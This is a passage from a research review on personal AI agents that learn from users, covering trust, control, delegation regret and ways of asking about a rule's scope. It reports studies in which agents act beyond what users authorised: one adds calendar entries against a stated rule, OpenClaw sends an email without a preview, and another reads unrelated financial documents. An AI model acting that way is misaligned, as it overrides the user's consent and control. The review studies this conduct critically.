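Lau argues that users will quickly lose faith in a system that is 99% accurate if the other 1% of its actions can be destructive. This is her judgement as a designer, and she gives no measurements of trust, but a simple calculation supports her. If each run has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure passes one half after 69 runs (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50). An administrator might well run a useful procedure that often. For someone filing receipts, the same failure rate would mean occasionally looking for one in the wrong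 folder. A fair test of over-generalisation would therefore have to compare mistakes that do equal damage.

CoScripter's users could read its scripts, which Lau recommends as a way to encourage trust, but they still had trouble noticing failures. When the software misread one step, the rest of the script usually went wrong, yet CoScripter would report that it had finished successfully. Few users watched closely enough to catch this. If an agent over-generalises in the background, a user could likewise go on trusting it for a long time, until she notices a problem such as a missing receipt.

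It is also risky to infer distrust when people stop using an agent. SMARTedit's users found that they could do simple edits faster by hand than by switching to a separate editor, and several CoScripter users said that finding the right script took longer than doing the task. These people may have trusted the software but had no reason to use it for those tasks.

Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, asked more directly what affects trust. They studied test users of CALO, a complex agent that adapted to its user, and identified eight themes that significantly affected users' trust. They concluded that an agent able to explain itself could address most of the concerns users raised. That conclusion is reasonable given those concerns, but it doesn't show how much trust an explanation would restore after a mistake.

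An explanation might even lower trust, and rightly so. If the agent explains that it filed a lunch receipt under "Travel" because all receipts go there, the user learns that it will do the same with every other receipt. The problem is narrower if the agent explains that it misread "taxi" in the restaurant's address. Either way, she can adjust her trust accordingly, which the thermostat owners had no good way to do.

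### Correct results and unwanted actions

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) separates an unwanted action from a wrong result. Its 30 participants, mostly students, were familiar with language models and agents. Each read four logs of a simulated week in which an agent helped someone with study sessions, grocery shopping, deliveries or preparing a workshop.

In every log, the user had said whether the agent should ask for approval or go ahead without it. One agent always complied. Another kept asking although the user had told it to go ahead, and a third kept acting without approval although the user had told it to ask. The fourth complied only some of the time. All four did the task correctly every time. After reading the log up to days 2, 4 and 7, participants imagined they were the user and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5.

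In the study-session log, a user taking a language class tells the agent on day 1 to get her confirmation before adding any review session or reminder. On day 2, the agent proposes a session on café phrases and adds it once she agrees. She repeats the rule on day 3. On day 4, the agent adds a session on asking for directions and a reminder, and tells her afterwards. The slot is free and nothing else in the calendar changes.

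Average trust fell by 1.86 points on the five-point scale when the agent broke the user's rule after an action that respected it. One participant saw no major harm in what the agent had done but trusted it less "because it handled things differently from what was requested". So an agent can lose a user's trust by taking an action the user had not agreed to, even if the result is correct.

Correctness still mattered a great deal in other parts of the survey. Participants chose the agent with correct content in 92.2% of comparisons. When the content was equally good, they chose the agent that respected the user's rule in 88.3%. However, they would accept help that the agent prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even if it needed correcting the next morning, but accepted correct help that competed with the user's current task in only 26.7%. These acceptance figures don't measure how much participants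 would trust the agent afterwards.

In some comparisons, participants chose between an agent that followed the user's rule but left out a detail, such as the translation of one phrase, and an agent that finished the work but broke the rule. They chose the agent that followed the rule 68.3% of the time when the user wanted to approve actions first, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead. They minded an unapproved action more than an unnecessary question. But trust also declined in the log where the agent kept asking, and one participant reported losing trust after it had twice asked for approval against instructions.

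This favours asking when an agent isn't sure how far a permission extends. If the agent wrongly takes approval of a taxi claim to cover hotel claims, it acts without consent, whereas if it asks when the approval did cover hotels, the user has to answer an unnecessary question.

However, the study does not test how people react to an over-generalised lesson. The user in the language-class log had stated her rule twice, so the agent did not have to infer it from examples. The agent could still have over-generalised from day 2, when she told it to "Go ahead with this one". An agent that took this as standing permission would act exactly as this one does on day 4. But the log gives no reason for the agent's action, so participants could have put it down to a misunderstanding, a fault or disregard for the rule, and might have forgiven some of these more readily than others.

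Reading an agent's logs is also a weak substitute for using one. Participants completed the 14-scenario survey in about 40 to 60 minutes on average. Nothing appeared in their own calendars, and they had nothing to undo. They rated how much they would trust the agent, but never had to decide whether to give it another task of their own. The survey page showed them the user's rule, a note that the agent had acted without asking, and their previous rating. In ordinary use, someone might overlook an extra calendar entry or be glad of it.

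Participants may also have been judging obedience more than reporting how they would feel. Oh and colleagues asked them how they would personally want an agent to handle such tasks. When the content was of equal quality, participants chose the agent that followed the user's rule 85.7% of the time if they shared the user's preference, and 90.6% of the time if they didn't. This suggests that they took the role of the fictional user seriously. But someone who would be happy for an agent to book her study sessions might lose much less trust in real life than she reported in that role.

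Having language models rate trust would be cheaper, and Oh and colleagues tried this with agents working for simulated users. The models' trust ratings correlated fairly strongly with the quality of the agents' work (0.70), but only weakly with whether the agents asked or acted when the user preferred them to (0.23). Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preference only 52.4% of the time but still received 4.72 out of 5 for understandability, one of the five aspects of trust that the models rated. Ratings from simulated users could therefore fail to show the loss of trust that the human participants reported.

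### Trust in an agent that misjudges the user

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) gives a reason to doubt that users reliably lose trust in agents that misjudge them. If they did, they should be less satisfied with an agent that represents them poorly. Fell worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build agents that would represent their preferences on household energy matters, such as electricity tariffs and when to charge an electric car.

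Each participant completed a survey about their values, personality, home and attitudes. A language model used the answers to write a description of the person, beginning with the word "you". In an online interview scheduled for an hour, the participant corrected the description, tried out the agent and refined it. The participant later answered questions about five energy scenarios, and Fell separately put the same scenarios to the agent.

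Most participants came to feel that their agents represented them well, and some felt that the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But the agents' answers only partly matched the participants' own, and were more similar to one another, more decisive and more abstract. Fell argues that taking part in an agent's design and being able to see how it works can act as an "overtrust engine" that increases trust while hiding mismatches.

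Some of those mismatches may have come from over-generalisation. Each agent works from a summary of its owner's survey and interview, and has to extend it to situations that neither may have covered. Someone who says that saving money matters most might still refuse to have her power interrupted on a winter evening. But the agents were also more alike than their owners were, so some of the mismatch probably came from the language model's own tendencies rather than from anything it had learned about one person.

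The study is too small to show how common such misplaced trust is. It also had no comparison group of people who received a finished agent without helping to make it, so it can't show that taking part caused the misplaced trust. Fell chose energy as the subject partly because people tend not to have strong, settled views about it, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is representing a preference or helping to form one. A participant might disagree with her agent because it misjudged her, or because she was making up her mind as she filled in the survey. A frequent traveller, by contrast, would probably notice sooner if an agent was wrong about which flights she likes.

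The participants were also judging descriptions and answers, not anything an agent had done for them. At the start, they all preferred an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust. Although they viewed the finished agents favourably, they may not have been willing to let the agents switch tariffs for them.

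Still, the result is relevant to agents that learn from demonstrations, because a user who records a task, reads the resulting skill and corrects a line or two has also helped to make her agent. She has good reason to trust the lines she checked, but much less reason to trust the agent to judge when to use the skill, since she may never have seen it do so.

### Is over-generalisation worse than other errors?

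None of these studies separates over-generalisation from other kinds of error. The thermostat study includes real over-generalisation, but the owners also had to deal with faulty sensing and software that explained very little. Oh and colleagues controlled the results carefully, but their agents broke stated rules rather than misjudging how widely a lesson applied.

The missing comparison is between the first two rows of the receipts table. One group of users would have an agent that misfiles restaurant receipts because its rule is too broad. Another would have an agent that misfiles the same number of receipts at random, causing the same inconvenience. Researchers would need to ask about trust in each kind of task separately. If the first group lost trust only in how the agent handles restaurant receipts, its trust would be better calibrated than that of a group that lost trust in everything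 the agent does.

It is reasonable to expect over-generalisation to lower trust when users notice it, because it often leads to wrong results or actions they didn't want. There is no good evidence that it lowers trust more than an equally harmful mistake of another kind. It may lower trust less if users can see the rule behind it.

### Does trust recover?

In the study by Oh and colleagues, trust partly recovered when an agent that had broken the user's rule went back to respecting it. Average trust rose by 1.27 points, compared with a fall of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting the rule to breaking it. When the agent complied, broke the rule and then complied again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. One participant explained that there was no guarantee the agent wouldn't go back to its earlier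 behaviour.

The figures for that sequence may come from very few people. Thirty whole-number ratings can average 4.70 or 4.73, but not 4.71. All three averages are possible with seven ratings, or a multiple of seven, so perhaps only seven participants saw that version. The sequence also ends after a single good action. After a few more, trust might have returned to its starting point or levelled off below it. The participant who doubted that the agent would keep complying also thought an agent has to behave well for a long time after one wrong action to recover trust. The simulated week was too short to test this.

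Oh and colleagues also found that trust rose by only 0.17 points when one compliant action followed another, and fell by 0.44 when one breach followed another. This looks like further evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain, but the scale's upper limit could explain some of the difference, because an agent that already scores 4.43 out of 5 can gain at most 0.57 points.

The thermostat study covers a longer period but has no trust ratings, so it shows only what people did. When the learning went wrong, several owners kept relying on it but changed how they taught it. One had adjusted his thermostat constantly in the first week because it was fun, and it memorised a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased the schedule, started again and then made no more than three changes a day. Others corrected the schedule by hand and checked it for a while. Once they were content with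 it, most participants paid less attention, which could mean that they trusted the thermostat again or that they had lost interest.

Another owner turned Auto-Away off for good after it came on while he was working at home and the temperature climbed to about 80°F (27°C). He wasn't sure that turning it off would solve the problem, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours so that it would register him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, and he regretted having disabled the feature. He still left it off because he suspected that it would make the same mistake again, which meant he couldn't find out whether he was right.

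## How does being learned from affect a user's sense of control?

A user can fully control one part of what an agent does and have no control over another. The thermostat owner, for example, could switch Auto-Away off but could not correct what it inferred from its sensor.

A user's control over an agent that learns from them can be divided into four parts: what the agent observes, what it infers, when it acts, and whether the user can undo the result. In each row of this table, the agent does its task correctly, but the user still loses some control.

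| Control over | What the user wants to decide | How an accurate agent can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Which screens, files and messages the agent may see | It files a taxi receipt correctly after reading the medical bills in the same folder |
| Inference | Which conclusions about her it may draw and keep | It works out from her taxi rides, correctly, that she is seeing a divorce lawyer |
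| Action | When it may go ahead | It submits a correct claim while she is still deciding whether to charge the ride to her employer |
| Undoing | Whether she can put things back | It emails a correct claim to her manager, and she can't recall it |

A user can also feel more or less in control than she is. A stop button may reassure her even if the agent usually finishes before she can press it. Or she may feel powerless because she never found the setting that would have helped.

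### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Maes and Kozierok had taken seriously Ben Shneiderman's warning about loss of control. Shneiderman debated Maes at two conferences in 1997, and excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). *Direct manipulation* was Shneiderman's term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can reverse each small step.

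Shneiderman thought that visual interfaces make better use of people's eyesight than agents do. One of his examples plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by their age and the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Some odd lines on the display looked like a bug. When his team clicked on them, they found young people from one county who had all been brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern like this.

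His main concern, though, was that users take responsibility for what they did with a computer, and he thought they would do so only if they could predict the results. He said that pilots and nuclear control room operators switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do, even if it might have helped.

Maes replied that better displays would not reduce the amount of work. People used computers for more and more tasks, the web changed constantly without their doing anything, and most new users had no training. At some point a person with too much to do has to delegate. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't fix it, because she didn't want to bother with cars.

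She denied that delegating meant giving up all control. In Kasbah, a marketplace her group had built, a user could tell an agent to sell a CD for $12, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months. The user controlled the price limits and the deadline, and left the haggling to the agent. This is a good argument for delegation but a weaker one for agents that learn, because Kasbah's users stated their limits, and an agent that had to infer the $9 minimum from past sales might get it wrong.

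Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting adaptive software below the level that users deal with, as long as what they saw stayed predictable. When he saved a file, the computer adjusted where it put the data on the disk, but he could always get the file back. A personal agent's learning is hard to keep out of sight in this way, because users care which folder a receipt goes into or which flight the agent books, while they don't care which part of the disk holds a file.

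Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they studied different problems. He worked with professionals and well-organised data, while her users were untrained and her main subject was the web. She also said she had chosen tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm. That choice makes her position easier to defend, but it applies to much less of what agents do in 2026, when they can send mail and spend money.

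During the debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the event, and almost all his pictures came out unusable. Nobody had told him that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was usually the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and thought Wexelblat and the manufacturer might share the rest. The camera had worked as its designers intended, but Wexelblat couldn't control the result without knowing what it would focus on.

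By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman said he could have written her closing slide himself. He also wanted tools for making graphical macros, and found it embarrassing that graphical interfaces still had none. He would probably have objected less to a skill that a user records, reads and starts herself than to an agent that learns her habits by watching.

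### When Eager took over

Cypher designed Eager, an agent for repetitive tasks, to learn in a way users could predict. Once Eager detected a pattern, it turned the next button, menu item or piece of text green before the user got to it. If the green item kept matching her next choice, she could click on Eager's icon and let it finish the task. Eager never asked her any questions; it treated choosing the green item as agreement and revised its program when she chose something else.

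Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks without telling them about Eager. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17. Six people worked out how to use it, three of them by clicking on the icon as soon as it appeared. Yet Cypher reports that all seven were uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over. One never clicked on the icon, so it isn't clear what that person was reacting to, but the other six were uneasy even though they had started Eager themselves and it had recognised what they were doing.

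Cypher made two changes in response. He had Eager save a copy of anything it was about to modify, so that users could undo a mistake. He also added a mode in which Eager paused for confirmation before each action, which gave users control over when it acted. When he described Eager again in 1993, he still listed testing these changes as future work.

The green highlighting showed the next step but not where the program would stop, and neither change fixed this. Cypher imagined a user who expects an agent to delete the documents in one folder and then watches it delete every document on the disk. Each highlighted step would have looked right until the agent left the folder. Eager avoided this by stopping at the end of the first collection it was working through, but users had to let it run to find that out.

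### Feedback and review

Critics said that intelligent interfaces misled users and took control away from them. Brad Myers, who built several programming-by-demonstration systems, responded to this criticism. His answer was to give users continuous feedback about what the software was doing and chances to review and correct its work. He still described the usability of intelligent agents as an unsolved research problem.

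Peridot, which let designers build menus and scroll bars by example, asked the user to confirm every inference. People tended to answer yes to everything because they assumed the computer knew what it was doing, so they hardly used their final say over each inference. A user who approves every step of Eager's work without looking is in the same position.

A later system, Pursuit, did better by making its programs easier to read. It showed operations on files as a comic strip, with pictures of the files before and after each step. In user studies, people who couldn't program created correct programs more easily with these pictures than with an equivalent written version. So Myers's answer to the critics is convincing when users can understand the feedback, have a reason to look at it, and see it before the agent acts. Reviewing an email after the agent has sent it gives the user no control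 over that email.

### What the agent sees and infers

Eager and Myers's systems both learned from work inside particular applications. Current agents may see a whole screen, including things unrelated to the task. In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China, 14 of them men, who already used agents that operate a screen. Many had no clear idea what these agents collected or who received it. Some believed, without evidence, that the agents used their data for training.

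The participants emphasised screenshots more than any other point of control. One wanted to see what the agent had captured and whether it had blurred anything. Participants also cared about payments and private information but had little interest in approving routine steps. One said, "you wouldn't want to micromanage every single step".

Some of their worries were about inference. One participant said that a record of where people live and what they buy would allow someone to estimate how well off they are. Hiding the user's bank balance would not prevent this, because the estimate comes from facts that each look harmless. To control the estimate, the user would need to see it. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman praised a principle on one of Maes's slides, that designers should make the user model available to the user, and complained that most work on agents ignored it. A memory file that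 the user can open partly meets this principle, but the user can correct only the conclusions that the agent has written down.

Several participants protected themselves by limiting what the agent could find. They used private browsing windows and separate accounts, cleared their histories or made up data. This may be sensible when an agent only carries out a task, but it gives an agent that learns less to learn from, and the agent may treat the made-up data as true.

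Zhang and colleagues built PrivWeb to give users a less demanding way to control what an agent observes. It sits between the browser and the agent, and uses a language model on the user's computer to look for private information on each page. PrivWeb removes what it finds before the agent receives the page, unless the user allows the agent to see it. For financial information, identity details, online accounts and email addresses, it pauses the task and asks the user. For other private information, including names and health information, it highlights the item for about three seconds and lets the task continue.

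Fourteen people compared PrivWeb with a version that notified them but gave them no control, and with one that did neither. PrivWeb lowered their sense of privacy risk and strengthened their sense of agency without requiring more mental effort. But in a separate technical test, the model that PrivWeb uses averaged only 75.4% accuracy at detecting private information, and 72.5% for identity details. A user who sees some items highlighted might reasonably assume that PrivWeb has caught the rest, and she would feel more in control than she is. The fixed categories also reflect someone else's judgement, so a user who cares more about her health records than her email address would be interrupted over the wrong information.

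### Delegation regret

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied control over when an agent acts. They use *delegation regret* to mean what a user feels when an agent does a task competently but goes further than she would have authorised. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions.

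After each task, participants gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. They rated the agent's success, their trust in it, how much supervision it needed, how useful it was and how well they understood, before it acted, what it would do. They also rated how much they wanted it to ask before acting and how much they wanted to check the result themselves. The table shows the average scores for three of these ratings.

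| Task | Success | Usefulness | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 4.30 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.45 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 4.35 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 4.05 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest for the email task, in which OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview. When asked what was most confusing or risky, all 20 participants mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One said that sending without a check might be risky but that the agent had done a good job with the information it had.

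Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the dissatisfaction came from unauthorised action, not poor output. The comments support this, but the ratings are less clear, because the email also scored lowest for success and usefulness, by a wide margin. Some participants may have wanted to approve the email because they thought it could have been better, or they may have marked down a good email because they disliked how the agent sent it. Group averages can't separate these explanations. Participants also didn't rate regret itself. The researchers inferred it from comments and from participants' wish to give approval, and a question about risk naturally draws out complaints.

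"Unauthorised" also needs qualifying, because the task was to draft and send an email. One participant acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. That is reasonable, because there was no email to approve when the participant gave the instruction. An agent interprets permission too broadly if it treats an instruction to write to a professor as approval of whatever message it drafts.

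The other tasks provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the quality of the email. In the planning task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight participants, although they generally found the schedule useful. When the agent searched for the tuition deadline, several participants were concerned that it had read unrelated financial documents. The agent was highly successful at that task, so their concern was about what it had observed.

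Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people object most when an action is irreversible and other people can see it, and that high stakes alone don't produce the same reaction. The submission check was supposed to be the high-stakes case, but OpenClaw only identified the right file without submitting it, so the student still made the final decision. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. The researchers acknowledge both problems and say that a further study would have to vary reversibility and visibility separately. The results are good evidence that these students wanted to see an email before it went out, but weaker evidence about why.

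### How much control is enough?

Users who want a say in the result may be satisfied with a small one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied why people often refuse to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own and those of an algorithm that experts had built. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were better as a result.

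This held even when the participants could make only very limited changes. Dietvorst and colleagues took this to mean that people wanted some control over the outcome, rather than as much as possible. That is encouraging for the designer of a personal agent, who can't ask the user to approve everything. It also fits the students' reactions to the email, since a preview with an edit button would have let them change a word or two before it was sent.

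However, the forecasting tasks differ from a personal agent's work in several ways. Participants could adjust a forecast before it counted, so the experiments didn't involve irreversible actions. The algorithm didn't learn from watching the participants, so the results offer little evidence about control over what an agent observes or infers. Each forecast also had a right answer, which the algorithm was better at finding. When an agent chooses between two acceptable flights, the user knows best which one she wants, and her changes are more likely to improve the result than to spoil it.

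The finding can also be read as a warning. If people will accept an imperfect algorithm once they can adjust it slightly, a company could win them over with a few minor settings without giving them control of anything that matters. Not everyone starts out reluctant, either. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and point to how widely people rely on automated recommendations for films, music and partners. Someone with that preference might hand over more control than she would want to on reflection.

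### Users want different kinds of help

The right amount of control also depends on the user. Before the OpenClaw study, Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students about how they preferred to work with automated systems. Of these, 42% were comfortable sharing control, 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help, 6% wanted to delegate fully and 5% wanted to do everything themselves.

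Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Polite Personal Agents*, looked at differences in the kind of help people want. In their example, a man schedules a Saturday meeting, although his agent knows that one of the people he invited never attends on Saturdays. The agent could warn him, suggest another date or do nothing. Its knowledge is correct whichever it does, but one user would welcome the suggestion and another would feel that the agent was taking over his calendar.

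Schiaffino and Amandi surveyed 42 people, and 60% could name situations in which they clearly preferred one kind of help over another. The other 40% couldn't, and most of them had little experience with personal agents. Schiaffino and Amandi think these people probably had preferences they had not yet discovered. If so, a settings page that asks new users when the agent may act would get unreliable answers from many of them. When asked about interruptions, 76% accepted them if the reason was important and relevant to them, 14% would not tolerate any, and 10% didn't object to them at all. The sample included members of the researchers' own group, who had built agents themselves, so these percentages may not apply to users in general.

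Schiaffino and Amandi wanted the agent to learn these preferences as well. It records each situation, what it did and how the user responded. If it warns the user about a scheduling problem and he asks for another date, it counts the warning as a failure, because he wanted a suggestion. It turns many such records into rules, such as interrupting him when his boss emails about a meeting. This could spare users from filling in settings they don't understand, but their control over when the agent acts then depends on something else it has learned. The agent could over-generalise here too. For example, it might conclude from a week of ignored warnings that the user never wants any.

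The agent would also have trouble with rare events. In the worked example, it considers a pattern only if it appears in at least 10% of recorded interactions. A user who pays her taxes once a year would never give the agent enough examples to learn that she wants to approve the payment first. She would have to set that preference herself, which the design allows.

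## What keeps a learned rule within the bounds the user meant?

Even if an agent sees too few tax payments to learn that its user wants to approve them, it could still work out that it should ask her, because a wrong payment would harm her far more than a question would. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how software can make this kind of decision.

Eric Horvitz wanted to combine agents with direct manipulation instead of taking a side in the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. His test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something because of it. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted to, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

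### Acting, asking or leaving alone

Horvitz's method is to work out the expected value of each option and take the best. Suppose that a wrongly filed receipt costs the user 9 minutes, because she has to hunt for it later. A receipt that belongs in "Travel" but stays in the inbox costs her 1 minute, and a question costs 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds. If p is the probability that the receipt belongs in the folder, the expected costs in minutes are:

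cost of filing = 9 × (1 − p)

cost of asking = 0.3

cost of leaving it alone = 1 × p

The table applies this to a receipt from a second taxi company, using the probabilities from the earlier example.

| What the user has filed under "Travel" | Chance that the new receipt belongs | File | Ask | Leave alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One receipt from the first company | 0.41 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 0.41 | Ask |
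| Three from the first company, chosen from the set she meant | 0.04 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 0.04 | Leave alone |
| Three from the first company, which just happened to arrive | 0.80 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | Ask |

With these costs, the agent should leave the receipt alone when p is below 0.3, file it when p is above about 0.97, and ask in between. These thresholds work like the mail clerk's "tell-me" and "do-it" settings, but they are calculated from the costs. In the last row, a "do-it" threshold of 0.75 would have let the agent file the receipt, even though filing had six times the expected cost of asking. LookOut's users could set either the outcome values or the thresholds directly.

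The harm from acting wrongly or failing to act also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should then be surer before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the agent should act even at a lower probability that the user wants help.

This sum understates the harm of frequent questions. The twentieth question of the day is probably more annoying than the first, and a user who gets many may stop reading them and say yes to everything, as Peridot's users did. A careless yes has the same effect as filing without asking. If the user gives one a fraction q of the time, the expected loss from asking about the receipt in the first row is 0.3 + 5.3q. Once q passes about 2%, the agent would do better to leave the receipt alone.

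The sum also leaves out the benefit of learning from the answer. If the user says yes, the agent can rule out "that company", and both remaining rules cover every taxi receipt. If she says no, only "that company" remains. Either way, the agent doesn't need to ask about taxis again, as long as her real rule is one of the three.

None of this helps if the probability is wrong. Some leading language models gave the same answer every time to a number puzzle that people answered in different ways. An agent that is equally sure about receipts might put p at 0.99 when it should be 0.41, and then file the receipt without asking.

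When an agent is unsure, it can sometimes do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user pick the day. A mail agent could label a receipt "Travel?" and leave it in the inbox. LookOut also waited before offering help, with a longer delay for longer emails, and withdrew a question if the user ignored it. Horvitz based the delays on data from several users but reported no test of whether LookOut's thresholds prevented mistakes or left users more satisfied.

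### Asking the user to explain a condition

An agent can also ask about the rule itself. *PUMICE* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019) began with a study of how people describe rules to a phone agent. Of those who had no app in front of them, 33% used a vague condition, such as "if it is daytime", compared with 9% of those who saw a screenshot with the relevant information, such as the current time.

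People also left out what the agent should do when the condition wasn't met. Of 39 descriptions, 18% omitted an alternative that the task needed, and another 33% left one for the listener to infer. One person told the agent to request an Uber if public transport was more than half a mile away, but didn't say to use public transport otherwise.

The PUMICE agent asks the user what a rule's condition means and what to do when it isn't met. When a user tells PUMICE to order an iced cappuccino if it's hot, the agent asks, "How do I tell whether it's hot?" The user says it's hot above 85°F (29°C) and shows the agent where to find the temperature in a weather app. She then demonstrates the coffee order, and PUMICE asks what to do if it's not hot.

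PUMICE also checks with the user before it reuses a condition in another task. If she later asks it to start a timer when the oven is hot, it recognises the word and asks whether "hot" means the same as in the coffee rule. She can keep the definition, change the threshold, or show the agent a different temperature to read. PUMICE stores each definition with the context it came from, so the coffee rule still uses 85°F after she sets the oven threshold to 400°F.

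A user who says "if it's a taxi receipt, put it in 'Travel'" hasn't said what happens to lunch receipts. Asking her would be especially useful because this is the point that examples leave unclear for longest. An agent that only watches has to guess why a lunch receipt is still in the inbox.

Ten people tested PUMICE in a laboratory. Each taught it four rules, one of which required adapting an existing definition of "hot" from air conditioning to coffee. All ten completed every task, each taking 19 to 25 minutes in total, and they rated its ease of use 6.2 out of 7 on average. A tutorial had encouraged them to explain conditions in terms of what apps can show, and they could keep trying until the rule worked.

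This is good evidence that people can answer PUMICE's questions. It doesn't show how many mistakes the questions prevent, because Li and colleagues had no comparison group using an agent that reused definitions without checking. The conversations also take time, and one participant said teaching the agent could take too long unless the task was very repetitive, since he could "do it with 5 taps". Another thought the agent should already know how to find out the weather.

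### Asking why the user chose something

A demonstration is similarly ambiguous when the user picks one item from a list. *APPINITE* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who taps a steakhouse in a restaurant app. She might want that particular restaurant, the second result, the closest restaurant or the cheapest steakhouse.

When a user's tap on a restaurant in a list is ambiguous, APPINITE delays the tap so that the list stays on the screen, and asks her why she chose that restaurant. It then uses her answer to search the items on the screen, marking the restaurant she tapped in red and any others that fit her description in white. If she said "a steakhouse in Midtown East" and two restaurants are marked, she can see that she needs to add something. Here the agent, rather than the user, highlights items to show how it has interpreted her description, and she corrects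 it.

Six people tested APPINITE in 20 situations each. In 106 of the 120 cases (88%), it produced the intended description on the first attempt, not counting speech-recognition errors, and participants fixed the rest by rewording. However, the experimenter had pointed to the feature each participant should mention. The test therefore shows that people can phrase a given reason in a way APPINITE can interpret, but not that they will name the right reason on their own. Five of the six participants were also graduate students in technical fields.

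The display can show the user that a description is too broad for the current screen, but she may not be able to tell from it that a description is wrong for later screens. If the closest steakhouse tonight is also the cheapest, "closest steakhouse" and "cheapest steakhouse" both highlight only the restaurant she tapped. The agent would need to try both descriptions on another evening's results to find out that they differ.

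### Showing rival rules or asking where they differ

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) presents FlashProg, a tool that extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few examples, such as author names in a bibliography, and FlashProg looks for programs that would pick out the same text, of which there may be as many as 10³⁰.

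FlashProg offers two ways to choose a program. In one, the user reads the leading program in English and swaps parts of it for alternatives from a list. Each alternative is listed with the number of highlights it would add or remove, and she can preview the result in her file. In the other, FlashProg runs the leading program and up to ten alternatives on the file, finds the first place where the leading program and an alternative disagree, and asks her what to highlight there. For example, it might ask whether an author's name is "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". Her answer becomes another example, and the search starts again.

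A mail agent could pick its questions the same way. After one taxi receipt, the probabilities of "that company", "all taxis" and "all receipts" were 0.59, 0.37 and 0.04. A question about a lunch receipt would probably waste time, because only the last rule covers it and the answer is almost certainly no. A question about another taxi company divides the probability almost evenly, so either answer teaches the agent a lot.

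Well-chosen questions can greatly reduce the work of teaching. In FlashProg's user study and most of its other tests, no field needed more than five rounds of questions. Mayer later proved in a doctoral thesis that, for a different kind of program, which turns structured data into text, choosing questions well reduces the number needed from cubic to linear in the size of the problem. For a problem of size 10, that means 10 questions instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

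Mayer and colleagues tested FlashProg on 29 people, who extracted data from three files with and without these features. The researchers measured errors by checking values they had chosen in advance as easy to get wrong. Both features significantly reduced errors without changing how long people took. Participants slightly preferred the questions for confidence in the result, which surprised the researchers because earlier users had asked to see the programs.

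One reason may be that the programs are hard to judge even in English. In the bibliography example, the correct program takes everything from the first space to the first full stop after a word in "CamelCase", which the researchers say is far from obvious even to a programmer. When Microsoft let users view the programs behind a related tool, one expert user responded, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." By contrast, people can usually recognise an author's name at a glance. All but one of the 29 participants had programmed before, so the difference may be larger for people who haven't.

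Asking only where rules disagree can miss errors, though. If the right rule isn't among the agent's candidates, as "rides to clients" wasn't earlier, the candidates may all agree on a receipt and be wrong, so the agent won't ask about it. Occasionally asking about a receipt on which the rules agree would provide some protection.

### Writing down the scope and its exceptions

Once the agent has learned where a rule stops, it can save the answer where the user can find it. In a skill or a memory file, a line such as "file taxi receipts under 'Travel'" contains the action and little else. A fuller entry might look like this:

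| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Move the message to "Travel" |
| Applies to | Receipts from any taxi company |
| Exceptions | Personal rides |
| Otherwise | Leave the message in the inbox |
| Evidence | One receipt the user moved, and her yes about a second company |
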